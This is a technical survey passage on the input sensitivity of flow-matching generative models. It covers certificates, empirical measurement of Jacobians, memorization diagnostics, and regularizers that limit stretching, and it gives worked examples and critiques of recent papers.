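The five drone-planning networks indicate the scale of published derivative certificates for trained flow-matching models. They involve two coordinates and five matrices, and their bounds are too large to use. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a useful deterministic certificate for the complete sampler of a large image or video model or a robot policy, including its attention layers, solver steps and guidance. Randomized smoothing has no comparable limit on network size, but its guarantee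 is weaker.

Verifiers have made more progress with generative models by proving properties of the output than by bounding the derivative. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) searches the space of starting noise for points whose outputs satisfy a requirement. It grows a box around each point for as long as a network verifier can prove that every output from the box satisfies the requirement. It then draws starting noise only from these boxes, so every sample satisfies the requirement even if the user doesn't know how far the output moves within a box.

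Restricting the noise to a few boxes reduces the variety of samples, and the loss grows with dimension. A box that extends one standard deviation either side of zero in each coordinate contains 68% of the noise in one dimension but only a fraction of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ in 100 dimensions. Sampling from a few such boxes may therefore leave out most of what the model could generate.

*VeriFlow* (2024) uses a flow model to help verify another network. The flow describes which inputs are typical, so that the verifier can avoid counterexamples that look nothing like real data. The resulting proof applies to the other network and does not bound the flow's own sensitivity.

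## Measured sensitivity of trained models

Anyone who can run a flow model can measure its response to a changed input, even if the model has no useful certificate. Each measurement gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant and certifies nothing, because a change of the same size at another input or in another direction may produce a larger response.

### Methods of measurement

The simplest method is the finite difference. One runs the sampler from x₀ and from x₀ + εz, where z is a direction and ε a small step, and divides the difference by ε:

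(T(x₀+εz) − T(x₀))/ε ≈ Jz.

The step has to be short enough for the map to be nearly linear across it. In the two-peaked example with narrow peaks (s = 0.25), a step of 0.0285 from the valley gives a stretching of 17.5, although the derivative there is 745. If the step is too short, rounding errors obscure the difference between the two outputs. Automatic differentiation avoids this trade-off by carrying the derivative through every operation of the network and the solver. It gives the Jacobian-vector product Jz with a small multiple of the computation needed for one sample. Rezvan and colleagues use finite differences, which they check by varying ε and by comparing them with automatic differentiation.

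Each Jacobian-vector product gives the derivative in one input direction, so computing the whole Jacobian of a CIFAR-10 model takes 3,072 products. Power iteration estimates the largest singular value, ‖J‖, with far fewer. It starts from a random unit vector u, computes JᵀJu, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along each singular direction by the square of its singular value, so the direction that J stretches most soon dominates. The estimate ‖Ju‖ never exceeds ‖J‖, and it converges slowly only when several singular values are nearly as large as the first.

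Random probes measure average sensitivity, which in high dimension can be far below the maximum. For random unit vectors u, the mean of ‖Ju‖² is the mean of the squared singular values of J. For the two peaks with s = 0.5 in 3,072 coordinates, J at the valley stretches one direction by 3.69 and every other direction by 0.5. A random probe gives about 0.50, one round of power iteration raises the estimate to 2.6, and a second raises it to 3.69. In general, the largest singular value can be up to √d times the root-mean-square value, a factor of 55 for CIFAR-10.

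### Reading the data's correlations from small changes

If z is a standard Gaussian vector, the change Jz has covariance JJᵀ. For Gaussian data, J = Σ^{1/2}, so this covariance equals the data covariance Σ. Small random changes to the noise then show which features vary together. Rezvan and colleagues test how well this works on non-Gaussian data.

Their synthetic test uses three Gaussian components in the plane. The table gives the average difference between the field's exact Jacobian and two substitutes.

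| Time t | Numerical estimate | Linear map of one component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | below 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 0.289 | 0.284 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.300 |
| 0.75 | 0.251 | 0.039 |
| 0.99 | 0.179 | below 0.001 |

Rezvan and colleagues conclude that the numerical products recover the analytical Jacobian. Their evidence is weak because the single-component map comes closer at four of the five times. The exact Jacobian is −I at the start and roughly I at the end, so an error of 0.058 is small but 0.179 is not.

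The agreement is better on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For two neighbouring pixels in images of the digit 5, the changes under random probes had a correlation of 0.867, compared with 0.881 for the pixel values themselves. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Rezvan and colleagues ran each generated face through a classifier and measured how the classifier's scores changed. The changes in the "pointy nose" and "rosy cheeks" scores had a correlation of 0.16, while the dataset's labels for the two features have a correlation of 0.40.

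The gap in the CelebA estimate probably has causes other than sample size. Rezvan and colleagues suggest that more samples would improve the estimate, but they used 10,000, which would normally put the sampling error of a correlation near 0.01. One likely cause is that they compare continuous scores with yes/no labels. Another is that the averaged JJᵀ equals the data covariance only if the map is linear. In the two-peaked example with s = 0.5, the mean of T′² is 1.68, while the variance of the data is 1.25.

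Rezvan and colleagues also kept only the 1,700 faces whose "heavy makeup" score hardly responded to the noise, and the correlation fell to 0.04. This is consistent with heavy makeup being a common cause of the other two labels. But selecting samples is not an intervention, as they emphasise, and they chose the threshold by hand.

### Memorization as a loss of sensitivity

The exact flow onto a finite training set maps all the noise in a given basin to the same output, so a model that has memorized its training images should hardly respond to most small perturbations. Wang bases a diagnostic on this, called finite-time spectral sensitivity, g(t). To estimate g(t), one perturbs the state of a run at time t in a random direction, finishes the run, and divides the size of the change in the output by the size of the perturbation. The estimate is the root-mean-square of this ratio over several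 runs.

Wang trained small networks of three architectures on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. The subsets ranged from 50 to 12,000 images (5,000 for Imagenette). For each model, he divided the minimum of g(t) over time by the same minimum for the model trained on the most images. This ratio was well below 1 for the smallest training sets, a drop he calls a spectral collapse. It rose with the number of images to about 1 at 1,000 and stayed there.

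The effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but there are few measurements. Each value of g(t) comes from 15 runs with one random direction each, and Wang trained two models per setting. The perturbation is a tenth as long as the state, or about 5.5 for CIFAR-10 noise, so the ratio describes a finite change rather than a derivative.

Random probes can also miss the steep parts of a memorizing map. Suppose a flow in 3,072 dimensions sends all noise to one of two training points, depending on the sign of the first coordinate. A random step with a tenth of the noise's length has about a 3% chance of changing that sign. Fifteen such probes all miss the jump about 60% of the time, and the measured sensitivity is then zero.

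Wang interprets the collapse as a fall in the effective number of directions along which the output can vary. That interpretation requires the largest singular value to be about the same in the memorizing and reference models, which he assumes without measuring. In the exact memorizing flow, the largest singular value is zero inside the basins and unbounded at their edges. The root-mean-square of the singular values does not isolate compression either. It is 70.7 for the singular values 0.01 and 100 in Wang's example, and would still be 70.7 if the smaller value were 1.

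The audit also needs a reference model trained on more of the same kind of data, because a low g(t) also results from data that vary little in most directions. Wang, however, presents the audit as needing no baseline data comparison. Because g(t) averages over starting points, it would hardly change if a model trained on a large dataset had memorized only one image in a thousand.

Pavlova and Wei (2025) look for the basins more directly in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*. They trained a denoising network on ten grayscale faces, added a little noise to one of these faces and denoised it, then added fresh noise to the result and denoised it again. The noise moved the image by about 8.1 each time, but the two denoised results were only about 0.3 apart. Two independent noise vectors of length 8.1 would normally put the noisy images 11.5 apart, so the network shrank the difference by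 a factor of almost 40.

When the test started with a face outside the training set, the first result was far from the original face but close to the second result. The network had apparently moved the new face to a training image, then returned it to the same image the second time. With 100,000 training faces, the two results were much further apart, so this larger model's training images were not isolated points of attraction. Unlike Wang's test, this one requires starting images, but it shows where the perturbed inputs end up.

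### Sensitivity at different stages of sampling

A disturbance can also enter during a run. In *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching*, Gagneux, Martin and colleagues (2025) added a fixed pattern to the network's prediction of the finished image during only one of three intervals, t = 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.6 or 0.6 to 0.9. The patterns included uniform brightness shifts and checkerboards with squares from 1 to 64 pixels wide. They scaled each pattern so that the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of denoising accuracy, fell by 10% in every interval.

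Two effects were measured on 128 × 128-pixel face images. The first was the distance between disturbed and undisturbed images generated from the same starting noise, averaged over 500 images. The second was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models.

Broad patterns had the greatest effect when added early in the flow. They changed the generated faces considerably while the FID stayed low, so a low FID does not show that a model is insensitive to a perturbation. Fine patterns had the greatest effect when added late. They left the images close to the originals but could raise the FID sharply, as the checkerboard with four-pixel squares did. The finest checkerboard, with one-pixel squares, made no significant difference because the rest of the flow removed it.

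The Gaussian formula explains much of this behaviour. In a direction where the data have standard deviation s, the flow multiplies a displacement added at time t by s/σₜ by the end. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so s is larger for broad patterns than for fine ones. The table gives the factor at the middle of each interval.

| Direction | Entered at t = 0.15 | Entered at t = 0.45 | Entered at t = 0.75 |
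|---|---|---|---|
| Broad pattern, s = 10 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Fine pattern, s = 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The flow has more time to amplify broad disturbances and remove fine ones when they occur early. Real images are not Gaussian, and the formula also leaves out the possibility that an early disturbance may change which face the model generates.

Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, measured the effect of disturbed conditioning on π0, a robot policy that takes ten solver steps. They changed the camera image at a single early step, restored the original image for all later steps, and tracked how far the velocities deviated from those of an undisturbed run. The deviation first shrank and then grew again about threefold, even though the original image was back in place. The immediate deviation was largest when the image was changed at the third or fourth step, but the deviations caused at these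 later steps did not grow more strongly afterwards.

The exact flow of the two-peaked example behaves similarly. With s = 0.5, the distance between two paths on either side of zero shrinks to 0.77 of its starting value before it grows by a factor of 4.8. The comparison is only qualitative, because Tae and Lee tracked differences in velocity rather than position. They also chose the disturbance for its effect, so a random change to the camera image might grow less.

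### The field's Jacobian along sampled paths

Gagneux and colleagues also estimated the largest singular value of ∇v by power iteration along 1,000 paths of CIFAR-10 models, and did the same for the exact field of the finite training set. The exact field has a sharp peak near t = 0.2, where its paths separate towards different training images. None of the trained networks reproduced this peak. Between about t = 0.3 and t = 0.8, the trained networks had larger values than the exact field, and the best-performing networks had the largest. A test on small ImageNet images also showed a gap between the trained and exact fields.

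The peak comes early, unlike in the two-peaked example, where most of the separation happens in the second half, because images lie much further apart than the peaks at −1 and +1. If two training images are 20 apart, the corresponding centres at t = 0.2 are 4 apart, while the remaining noise has a standard deviation of only 0.8 along the line between them. The exact field can therefore already distinguish these images, though the picture is still mostly noise.

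Contraction can also make the largest singular value of ∇v large, so Gagneux and colleagues are not generally right to interpret it as the rate at which paths diverge. Between t = 0.3 and t = 0.8, the exact field mostly contracts towards a single training image, which gives ‖∇v‖ = 1/(1−t) without any divergence. The trained networks exceed this value. If the Jacobian of the predicted image has no negative eigenvalues, as in an exact field, contraction alone cannot raise ‖∇v‖ above 1/(1−t), so some direction must be expanding. The trained networks therefore probably separate paths in this interval, when the exact field no longer does.

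*On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) finds a similar link between quality and sensitivity in larger models. It compares SiT-S and SiT-XL, a small and a large transformer for flow matching on images, and a version of SiT-XL trained to align its internal features with those of another vision network. The leading eigenvalues of the predicted image's Jacobian increased with the models' expected quality, from SiT-S to SiT-XL to the aligned SiT-XL. The top 100 eigenvalues of SiT-S decayed exponentially at every noise level, so its response was concentrated in a few directions. These eigenvalues were measured at single times and do not give the stretching over a complete run, during which the leading directions may change.

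### Random and chosen directions

Such concentration can make a model look insensitive in random tests, as in the CIFAR-10 comparison in *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators*. The paper estimates the leading singular directions of the whole sampling map with a randomized singular value decomposition, which applies J and its transpose to a small batch of random vectors. It relates these directions to changes that stay within the set of plausible images. Such changes survive the end of the flow, while changes that lead out of the set shrink.

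The same uneven spectrum makes the inverse map, from data to noise, almost as sensitive to a random change as to the worst-case change, unlike the forward map. Consider Gaussian data in 3,072 dimensions with standard deviation 1 in a tenth of the directions and 0.01 in the rest. The forward map scales a random change to the noise by a factor of 0.32, compared with 1 in the worst direction. The inverse map scales a random change to the data by a factor of 95, compared with 100 in the worst direction, because most of the change falls in the directions with standard deviation 0.01.

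The log-density still depends strongly on the direction of the change. A random change of length 0.1 to the data point, or about 0.002 per coordinate, lowers the log-density of a typical point by about 45 nats on average. A change of the same length that points directly away from the centre of the distribution in the thin directions lowers it by about 576 nats. This second change moves the recovered noise only slightly further than the random one does, but consistently outwards.

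Early studies of perturbed data in flow models were mostly about the densities that the models assign. Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that a flow can assign high density to images unlike its training data. Pope, Balaji and Feizi showed in 2020 that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can strongly affect its likelihood, and that training on changed images reduces this effect. *Multi-Scale Architectures Matter* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes both results and examines sensitivity in lossless compression, where a file's length depends on the probability that the model assigns to the image. A nearly invisible change reduced the compression ratio of one image from 2.5 to 1, so compression no longer saved any space.

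These flows consist of discrete layers. Xia and colleagues trace the weakness mainly to layers that send some of the variables straight to the output, where another network predicts their mean and spread. Their bound for these layers grows with the fifth power of the size of the variables and predictions. For the main part of the flow, let z be the latent code and L the Lipschitz constant of the map from image to code. Expanding the Gaussian log-density shows that a change of length δ lowers log φ(z) by at most

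Lδ‖z‖ + L²δ²/2.

The last term in their lemma is δ²/2, which is too small when L exceeds 1. They then proposed a regularized model that kept a compression ratio of 1.40 under attack, compared with 1.04 for the unprotected model. This weakness matters less for image generators and robot policies, which use only samples, than for compression systems, which need the density itself.

### The same noise in different models

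Some papers use "stability" and "robustness" for a different finding, that separately trained flow models often produce similar images from the same starting noise. *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching* (Briq, Kamp and colleagues, 2026) reports this for models trained on reduced or disjoint datasets, and for models with different architectures. It also reports removing up to 75% of the ImageNet training data without harming performance. An earlier paper by the same group, *The Amazing Stability of Flow Matching*, reports similar results on faces after removing half the data.

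This is stability to changes in the model, which does not imply stability to changes in the input. Two networks that learn the exact map for the narrow-peaked target agree on every sample, yet both stretch distances at the valley by a factor of 745. Conversely, a network that returns the same picture for every noise input is perfectly insensitive to its input, but a retrained copy might return a different picture.

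Briq and colleagues support their explanation with the exact flow onto a finite training set, which they ran from 1,000 noise vectors. They removed up to 90% of the training images at random, and fewer than 3% of the paths whose original end point was still in the dataset changed end point. With 90% of the images gone, about 90% of all paths must end somewhere new. The result resembles matching each noise vector to its nearest image, where removing other images does not change the match. It does not explain why trained networks produce similar new images, and networks must smooth the exact field to produce any new images.

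*Path Invariance and the Robustness of Flow Matching* (ICLR 2026) varies the probability path instead. On MNIST, models trained with four paths turned the same noise into similar digits, although one path made training unstable. The paper therefore rules out the choice of path as the main source of the stability. This result is expected for exact velocity fields, because changing the schedule doesn't change the sampling map when the noise is Gaussian and paired with the data at random. The experiment suggests that the trained networks approximated this shared map closely enough to produce similar samples.

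Agreement between trained models has limits. Gagneux and colleagues trained a model with a loss that emphasised times near t = 0.5, and it produced substantially different faces from the same noise. Pavlova and Wei compared two networks trained on disjoint sets of 100,000 faces. The networks predicted nearly the same denoising direction for very noisy images, but the cosine similarity between their predictions was 0.55 when the added noise had a standard deviation of 0.001. Two models can thus make similar predictions about the overall image but respond differently to a small perturbation near it.

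### Evidence for steep transitions

In the two-peaked example, the sampling map has a small slope within each peak and a large slope across the valley between them. *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (2025) describes the same behaviour in terms of phase transitions. Near the time when paths split towards different outcomes, a disturbance along an unstable direction grows exponentially over a short interval. The growth in the robot policy after its initial shrinkage fits this account, and the network trained on ten faces clearly has flat regions.

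The evidence for sharp transitions in well-trained image models is weaker. In the exact flow onto 50,000 training images, nearly every start lies close to a boundary between basins, which explains why Gagneux and colleagues saw a peak in an average over 1,000 paths. Trained networks show no such peak, which suggests that they don't keep these densely packed boundaries. They might still have a few steep boundaries between large groups of images, but an average would hardly reveal them, just as 1,000 random starts would probably miss the steepest part of the narrow-peaked map.

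The variety of the samples doesn't show whether the map has steep regions either. Two random noise vectors for CIFAR-10 are about 78 apart. If they produce images 40 apart, the ratio of output distance to input distance is only about one half, which a map with no steep region could produce. A better test would take pairs of noise vectors that lead to clearly different kinds of image and measure the largest singular value of the map's Jacobian at many points along the segment between them. A narrow spike would show a steep transition, and its height would give a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that random starts are unlikely to find.

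## Training methods that limit sensitivity

To make a model less sensitive, a developer can add a penalty to the training loss or build a limit into the network. Either may change the samples, because an exact map onto separated peaks has to be steep somewhere. Some methods limit the stretching only at the points checked during training, while others limit it at every input.

### Kinetic-energy and Jacobian penalties

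Penalties on continuous flows began partly as a way to save computation. When training maximises the density of the data, it often produces needlessly winding paths, which a solver needs many steps to follow. Finlay, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Neural ODE*, therefore penalized the kinetic energy of the paths and the Jacobian of the field:

∫₀¹ E[α‖v(x(t),t)‖² + β‖∇v(x(t),t)‖_F²] dt.

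The weights α and β set the strength of the two terms, and ‖∇v‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of ∇v. A program can estimate this sum without computing the whole matrix, because it equals the average squared length of ∇vᵀu over random Gaussian vectors u.

Many velocity fields turn the noise into the same distribution, so density training can reduce the kinetic energy with little loss of sample quality. In one dimension, this does not make the sampling map T less steep, because every flow that produces the target preserves order and therefore has the same T. For example, if the noise and the data have the same Gaussian distribution, a kinetic penalty removes the detour in which points move inwards and then back. The ordinary Grönwall bound falls from 2 to 1, but T is the identity with or without the penalty.

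In flow matching, the regression has only one best field, and the same penalty moves the learned field away from it. If we add α‖w(xₜ,t)‖² to the loss, the minimiser at each point is w = v/(1+α). In the two-peaked example, α = 0.1 lowers the stretching at the valley from 3.69 to 3.69^(1/1.1), or 3.28. With narrow peaks (s = 0.25), it falls from 745 to 408. But for Gaussian data with standard deviation s, the samples have standard deviation s^(1/1.1), which turns 10 into 8.1 and 0.1 into 0.12. An image model with this error would produce pictures with less overall contrast and some leftover fine noise.

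For the narrow-peaked target, the Jacobian penalty has a different weakness, because reducing it may widen the peaks more than it flattens the valley. In one dimension, log T′ is the integral of ∂v/∂x along the path, so the average penalty with β = 1 is at least the mean of (log T′)². This mean is about 0.95 for this target, and more than four fifths of it comes from starting points where the map contracts. Contraction by a factor of 0.3 gives about the same (log T′)² as expansion by a factor of 3.3, and the steep stretch at the valley is too improbable to contribute much to the mean.

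### Penalizing stretching in one-step models

A one-step model replaces the solver with a single network evaluation. In Mean Flow, a recent one-step model, the network predicts the average velocity u over a time interval of length h, so one evaluation moves a point z to φ(z) = z + h·u(z). If the interval covers the whole flow, φ is the sampling map. The training target contains a derivative of the network, which sometimes becomes so large that training fails.

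To prevent this, Zhang, Haberle and Geiger, in *Stable Mean Flow*, perturb z by a vector Δ of length δ in a random direction and add the penalty

μ·[max(0, ‖φ(z+Δ) − φ(z)‖ − ‖Δ‖)]².

This hinge penalty is zero when the two points end no further apart than they began, and it grows with the square of any excess. Unlike the Jacobian penalty, it does not penalize contraction.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered the FID from 2.92 to 2.86. On ImageNet, the penalized model reached 3.37 after 240 epochs, compared with the 3.43 published for Mean Flow, a difference that Zhang and colleagues do not consider substantial. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, Mean Flow collapsed after about 53,000 training steps, while the penalized model controlled its derivatives better. The paper measures image quality and training stability, but not how much the trained models' images change when the starting noise changes.

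A stronger penalty quickly made the samples worse. The table gives the FID from a sweep on CIFAR-10 with smaller batches. The model trained without the penalty had an FID of 86.7 in this sweep.

| Length of the perturbation, δ | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 85.4 | 127.4 | 224.5 |
| 0.01 | 79.9 | 134.5 | 253.7 |
| 0.02 | 95.2 | 187.4 | 331.2 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to excessive contraction. The size of the effect is surprising, however, because with δ = 0.01 and μ = 1, even a map that doubled every distance would add only 0.0001 to the loss. For the final models, the researchers applied the penalty early in training and then gradually reduced its weight.

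They also prove that the expected excess, ‖φ(z+Δ) − φ(z)‖ − ‖Δ‖, is at most 2δ. But a map that multiplies all distances by 10 has an excess of 9δ, so the bound cannot hold for every network that training might produce. If the network satisfies the constraint exactly, the excess is never positive and the bound adds no information. A second theorem bounds the derivative in the training target by a constant C, but they give no value for C. Neither theorem gives a certified radius.

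A sampling map that never expands distances cannot reproduce most image data. If the map has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the Poincaré inequality limits the variance of its samples to at most 1 in every direction. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the average brightness of CIFAR-10-sized images has a standard deviation of 0.2, then the standard deviation along the direction that brightens all pixels equally is 0.2·√3072, or about 11. The map therefore needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 11 to reproduce these images.

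A penalty that applies only when a random perturbation grows can miss a map that strongly stretches a single direction. Suppose a map on 3,072 coordinates stretches one direction tenfold and multiplies all others by 0.4. A random perturbation grows only if it lies unusually close to the stretched direction, which occurs in fewer than one test in a million. The penalty is therefore almost always zero, although the Lipschitz constant is at least 10.

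Searching for the most stretched direction at each tested point would reveal this map's sensitivity, but the space between those points would remain untested.

### Between the tested points

In high dimension, testing more points does little to shrink the gaps between them. The CIFAR-10 sweep used 500,000 training steps with 128 examples each, or 64 million tests per model. Even if every test had started from pure noise, the distance from a new noise vector to the nearest tested one would probably be more than 70, while two random noise vectors are typically about 78 apart.

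If the measured stretching is 1 at the nearest tested point, guaranteeing that it is at most 2 at the new point would require the second derivative of T to stay below about 1/70 along the whole segment between them. In the two-peaked example, this derivative reaches 17. A low penalty at the tested points therefore gives almost no information about the worst case elsewhere unless something else limits how quickly the network can change.

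### Penalizing derivatives over the whole space

One alternative is to integrate the penalty over the whole region that contains the data and the noise. Ruthotto and Treister (2026), in *Explicit Regularization for Flow Matching*, do this to prevent memorization. At each time t, they choose the field u that minimises

½E‖u(xₜ) − v_N(xₜ)‖² + (β/2)∫‖∇ᵏu(x)‖² dx,

where v_N is the exact field for the finite training set and the integral runs over a box in D dimensions. (They also allow a tiny extra penalty on the size of u.) The order k determines the kind of regularizer: k = 0 penalizes the field's values and gives the smallness regularizer, k = 1 gives the gradient regularizer and k = 2 the Hessian regularizer.

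Ruthotto and Treister want the field to depend continuously on the training data. Near a training point xᵢ, the unregularized field is close to (xᵢ − x)/(1−t), so moving xᵢ by ε changes the field by ε/(1−t), which grows without bound as t approaches 1. They prove that a derivative penalty prevents this growth if 2k > D, β stays above a fixed positive number and the training points are in general position. For the Hessian regularizer, this last condition means that the points do not all lie on one hyperplane. The change in the field is then at most a constant, the same at all times, multiplied by a power of the distance the training data moved.

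The dimension matters because a narrow bump can be cheap. A bump of height 1 and width ε has kth derivatives of order ε^(−k), and it occupies a volume of order ε^D, so its penalty is of order

ε^(D−2k).

The penalty grows as the bump narrows when 2k > D, but shrinks to zero when 2k < D, so the field can then follow the memorizing field around every training point with almost no penalty. Ruthotto and Treister prove that, in this second case, the regularized field approaches the memorizing one if β stays bounded. For CIFAR-10 images, D is 3,072, so satisfying 2k > D would require derivatives of order at least 1,537. With the Hessian regularizer (k = 2), a bump of width 0.1 would add only about 10⁻³⁰⁶⁸ to the penalty.

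The same calculation applies to other penalties on average squared derivatives. In high dimensions, such an average can be tiny even if the field has large, narrow spikes. A network may be unable to form spikes that narrow, but that limit comes from the network and its training, not from the small average.

Even when 2k > D, the theorem controls the field's values but not necessarily its slope. A pointwise bound on the slope requires one more derivative, so the Hessian regularizer guarantees such a bound only in one dimension. In two and three dimensions, the theorem does not guarantee that each starting point has a unique path. The regularizer also does not penalize linear fields, because their Hessian is zero, so only the fit to the data rules out a field such as v = 100x, whose flow multiplies distances by e¹⁰⁰.

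Allowing linear fields does, however, help produce good samples. Near t = 1, the exact field for smooth data with standard Gaussian noise approaches v = x wherever the density is positive. The Hessian regularizer leaves this field unchanged, while the gradient regularizer flattens it. The smallness regularizer multiplies v_N at each point by ρ/(ρ+β), where ρ is the density of xₜ. Towards the end of the flow, ρ becomes very large around each training point. Unless β grows quickly enough, the factor approaches 1 there, and the regularizer no longer shrinks the field where shrinkage is needed to prevent memorization.

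Ruthotto and Treister tested the regularizers on six distributions in one and two dimensions. They represented the field with splines, which are smooth piecewise polynomials, and solved for the best coefficients directly so imperfect training could not affect the result. They chose β at each time by fitting the field to 80% of the data and comparing its errors on the other 20%.

One target, the noisy circle, has points about 2 from the origin, with a radial standard deviation of 0.1 and three clusters of angles. The model was trained on 1,000 points, then trained again with the same β after every point was moved a small distance in a random direction. For a shift of one millionth, the distribution of the samples changed 68 times as much under the smallness regularizer as under the Hessian regularizer, and the field changed 108 times as much. These ratios are for one spline grid. Refining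 the grid made the smallness regularizer less stable but hardly changed the samples' response under the Hessian regularizer. Without a regularizer, moving the training points by 0.001 gave a completely different distribution, with a total variation distance of 1.00.

Like the earlier comparisons of retrained models, the test does not measure the sensitivity of the sampling map, because it perturbs the training data rather than the starting noise.

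The Hessian regularizer did not noticeably harm the samples in these small problems. The table compares the regularized model's total variation error with that of the best kernel density estimate, a standard method that places a small bump of probability at each data point. Both used 1,000 training points.

| Target | Hessian-regularized flow | Kernel density estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy circle | 8.4% | 12.6% |
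| Two spirals | 20.7% | 26.8% |
| Eight separated Gaussians | 12.4% | 11.9% |
| Checkerboard | 20.4% | 20.3% |

The flow did better on the two curved targets and about equally well on the two with separate pieces. The smallness regularizer had the largest error of the three on every target. In two dimensions, it produced isolated peaks 13 to 140 times as high as the largest true density. Ruthotto and Treister acknowledge that whether a neural network with a Hessian penalty would keep the stability is an open problem.

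### Penalizing a proven bound

A network's weights can give a sensitivity bound that holds at every input, and training can reduce that bound directly. Schmidt and Mateos (2026), in *Stability of Flow Models for Graph Signals*, do this for flows that generate one number for each node of a graph, such as the activity of each region in a brain network. The velocity field is a graph neural network. Each layer applies a polynomial of the symmetric matrix that describes the graph's connections to its input, and then applies an activation function.

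The graph acts as a conditioning input. Suppose that its connections change by a relative amount ε and that the field's output then changes by at most Γε times the size of the network's input. By the argument used earlier for conditioning, the finished signal changes by at most

Γε·C·(e^λ − 1)/λ,

apart from terms of order ε². Here λ is the field's one-sided constant and C is the largest size of the network's input along the path. Because the numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, Schmidt and Mateos compare the graphs and the signals after the best reordering.

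The factor Γ can be large, because it grows with the square root of the number of nodes and exponentially with the number of layers. For a network like theirs, with two layers and four hidden features, Γ is 294 for 20 nodes and 1,222 for 360 nodes if the filter constants are set to 1 and the alignment between the change and the graph is the worst possible.

Training has the most influence on the exponential factor. Schmidt and Mateos add 0.01·R to the flow-matching loss, where

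R = ∏_ℓ maxᵢ ‖Σₚ Θ_ℓₚ νᵢᵖ‖.

The matrices Θ_ℓₚ are the weights of layer ℓ, and the νᵢ are the eigenvalues of the graph's matrix. R is a product of layer norms, like the bounds computed for trained networks, but it includes each layer's response only at the graph's eigenvalues. It is an upper bound on the field's ordinary Lipschitz constant for all signals and times. The penalty is soft, so it doesn't guarantee that R will fall below a chosen limit, but the bound holds at whatever value R reaches. If training reduced R to 2, the sampling map would have a proven Lipschitz constant of at most e², about 7.4.

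The guarantee covers the graph used in training. The proof also applies the one-sided constant to the altered graph, whose eigenvalues are slightly different. This makes little difference when the changes to the graph are small, but a very poor estimate of the graph could have eigenvalues at which training never limited the response.

Penalizing the ordinary Lipschitz constant also discourages useful contraction. In a direction where the data have a small standard deviation s, the exact field contracts at a rate of up to about 1/(2s), or 5 for s = 0.1. The exact map is already insensitive in that direction, but the penalty favours slower contraction, which would leave too much noise there.

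Schmidt and Mateos tested the method on a synthetic graph with two communities of ten nodes and on brain scans of one person, with 360 regions and 1,190 time points. They trained on one graph and sampled with altered versions of it, using 100 Euler steps. For the brain scans, they made the altered versions by re-estimating the connections from as little as 1% of the available data. In both tests, the penalized model's signals changed less than the unpenalized model's. The penalized model's signal quality was better at every noise level on the synthetic graph, while on the brain scans it was about the same when the graph estimate was good and better when it was poor. The theoretical bounds held but were far above the measured changes, especially for the brain scans.

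These results cannot show whether the penalty merges separate peaks. In the synthetic data, signals vary with Gaussian noise around fixed means, +1 for one community and −1 for the other, and a linear filter then smooths them. The target is therefore a single Gaussian in 20 dimensions, and its exact sampling map has no steep region between peaks that the penalty could flatten.

### Adding a contracting stage

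A developer can also build contraction into the architecture. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Flow Matching via Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Reconstructions*, start from a trained flow-matching model. They run its solver during a short second phase of training and minimise

E‖T(x₀) − x₁‖²,

the squared distance between the output and a training example paired with the starting noise.

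This loss can reduce sensitivity by making the outputs less varied. If x₀ and x₁ are independent, the best T sends every starting point to the mean of the data, which in the two-peaked example is 0, the middle of the valley between the peaks. Pairing noise and data by optimal transport within each batch makes x₁ partly predictable from x₀, and Li and colleagues consider this step important for their method. In their toy experiment with several Gaussian clusters, errors occurred mostly at the boundaries between sets of starting points that lead to different clusters, and fine-tuning narrowed these bands of error. By isoperimetry, a map that puts fewer samples between clusters must be steeper, so the more accurate model was probably more sensitive at the boundaries.

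For robustness, they add a second stage that runs from t = 1 to t = 2:

dx/dt = ṽ(o,t) + A₀x + Σⱼ Aⱼfⱼ(Wⱼx).

Here o is the conditioning input, such as a robot's observation, and the fⱼ are increasing activation functions that pass through zero. The learned drift ṽ does not depend on x, so it cancels when we subtract two paths with the same observation. The remaining terms, which Li and colleagues call generalized artificial viscosity, determine whether the paths approach each other. Their theorem guarantees contraction if the matrices Aⱼ and Wⱼ satisfy certain matrix inequalities. It covers only this added stage and does not bound the stretching in the original flow.

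Enforcing the inequalities during training is difficult, so a corollary offers a simpler recipe. It claims that the stage contracts if every Wⱼ is diagonal with positive entries and every Aⱼ is a Hurwitz matrix, meaning that all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. As worded, this condition is not sufficient. Take W₁ = I, f₁(x) = x and the matrices

A₀ = [−1 10; 0 −1], A₁ = [−1 0; 10 −1],

with semicolons separating the rows. Both have −1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has the eigenvalue 8, so the stage multiplies some distances by e⁸, or about 3,000. A valid recipe needs a further restriction on the matrices. For example, it is enough for A₀ + A₀ᵀ to have only negative eigenvalues and for the other Aⱼ to be diagonal with negative entries.

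Long-run contraction also does not prevent differences from growing within a stage of length 1. With A₀ alone, all differences eventually decay toward zero, but some are 3.7 times as large at t = 2 as at t = 1. A certificate needs a negative one-sided constant, but that of A₀ is +4.

Suppose the stage does have a one-sided constant of −c. If a changed observation alters ṽ by at most e, and the two paths are r apart when the stage begins, their final distance is at most

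r·e^(−c) + e·(1 − e^(−c))/c.

For c = 2, this is 0.14r + 0.43e. The stage shrinks differences left by the original flow, but the contraction theorem does not limit e, so it cannot by itself bound the response to a noisy observation.

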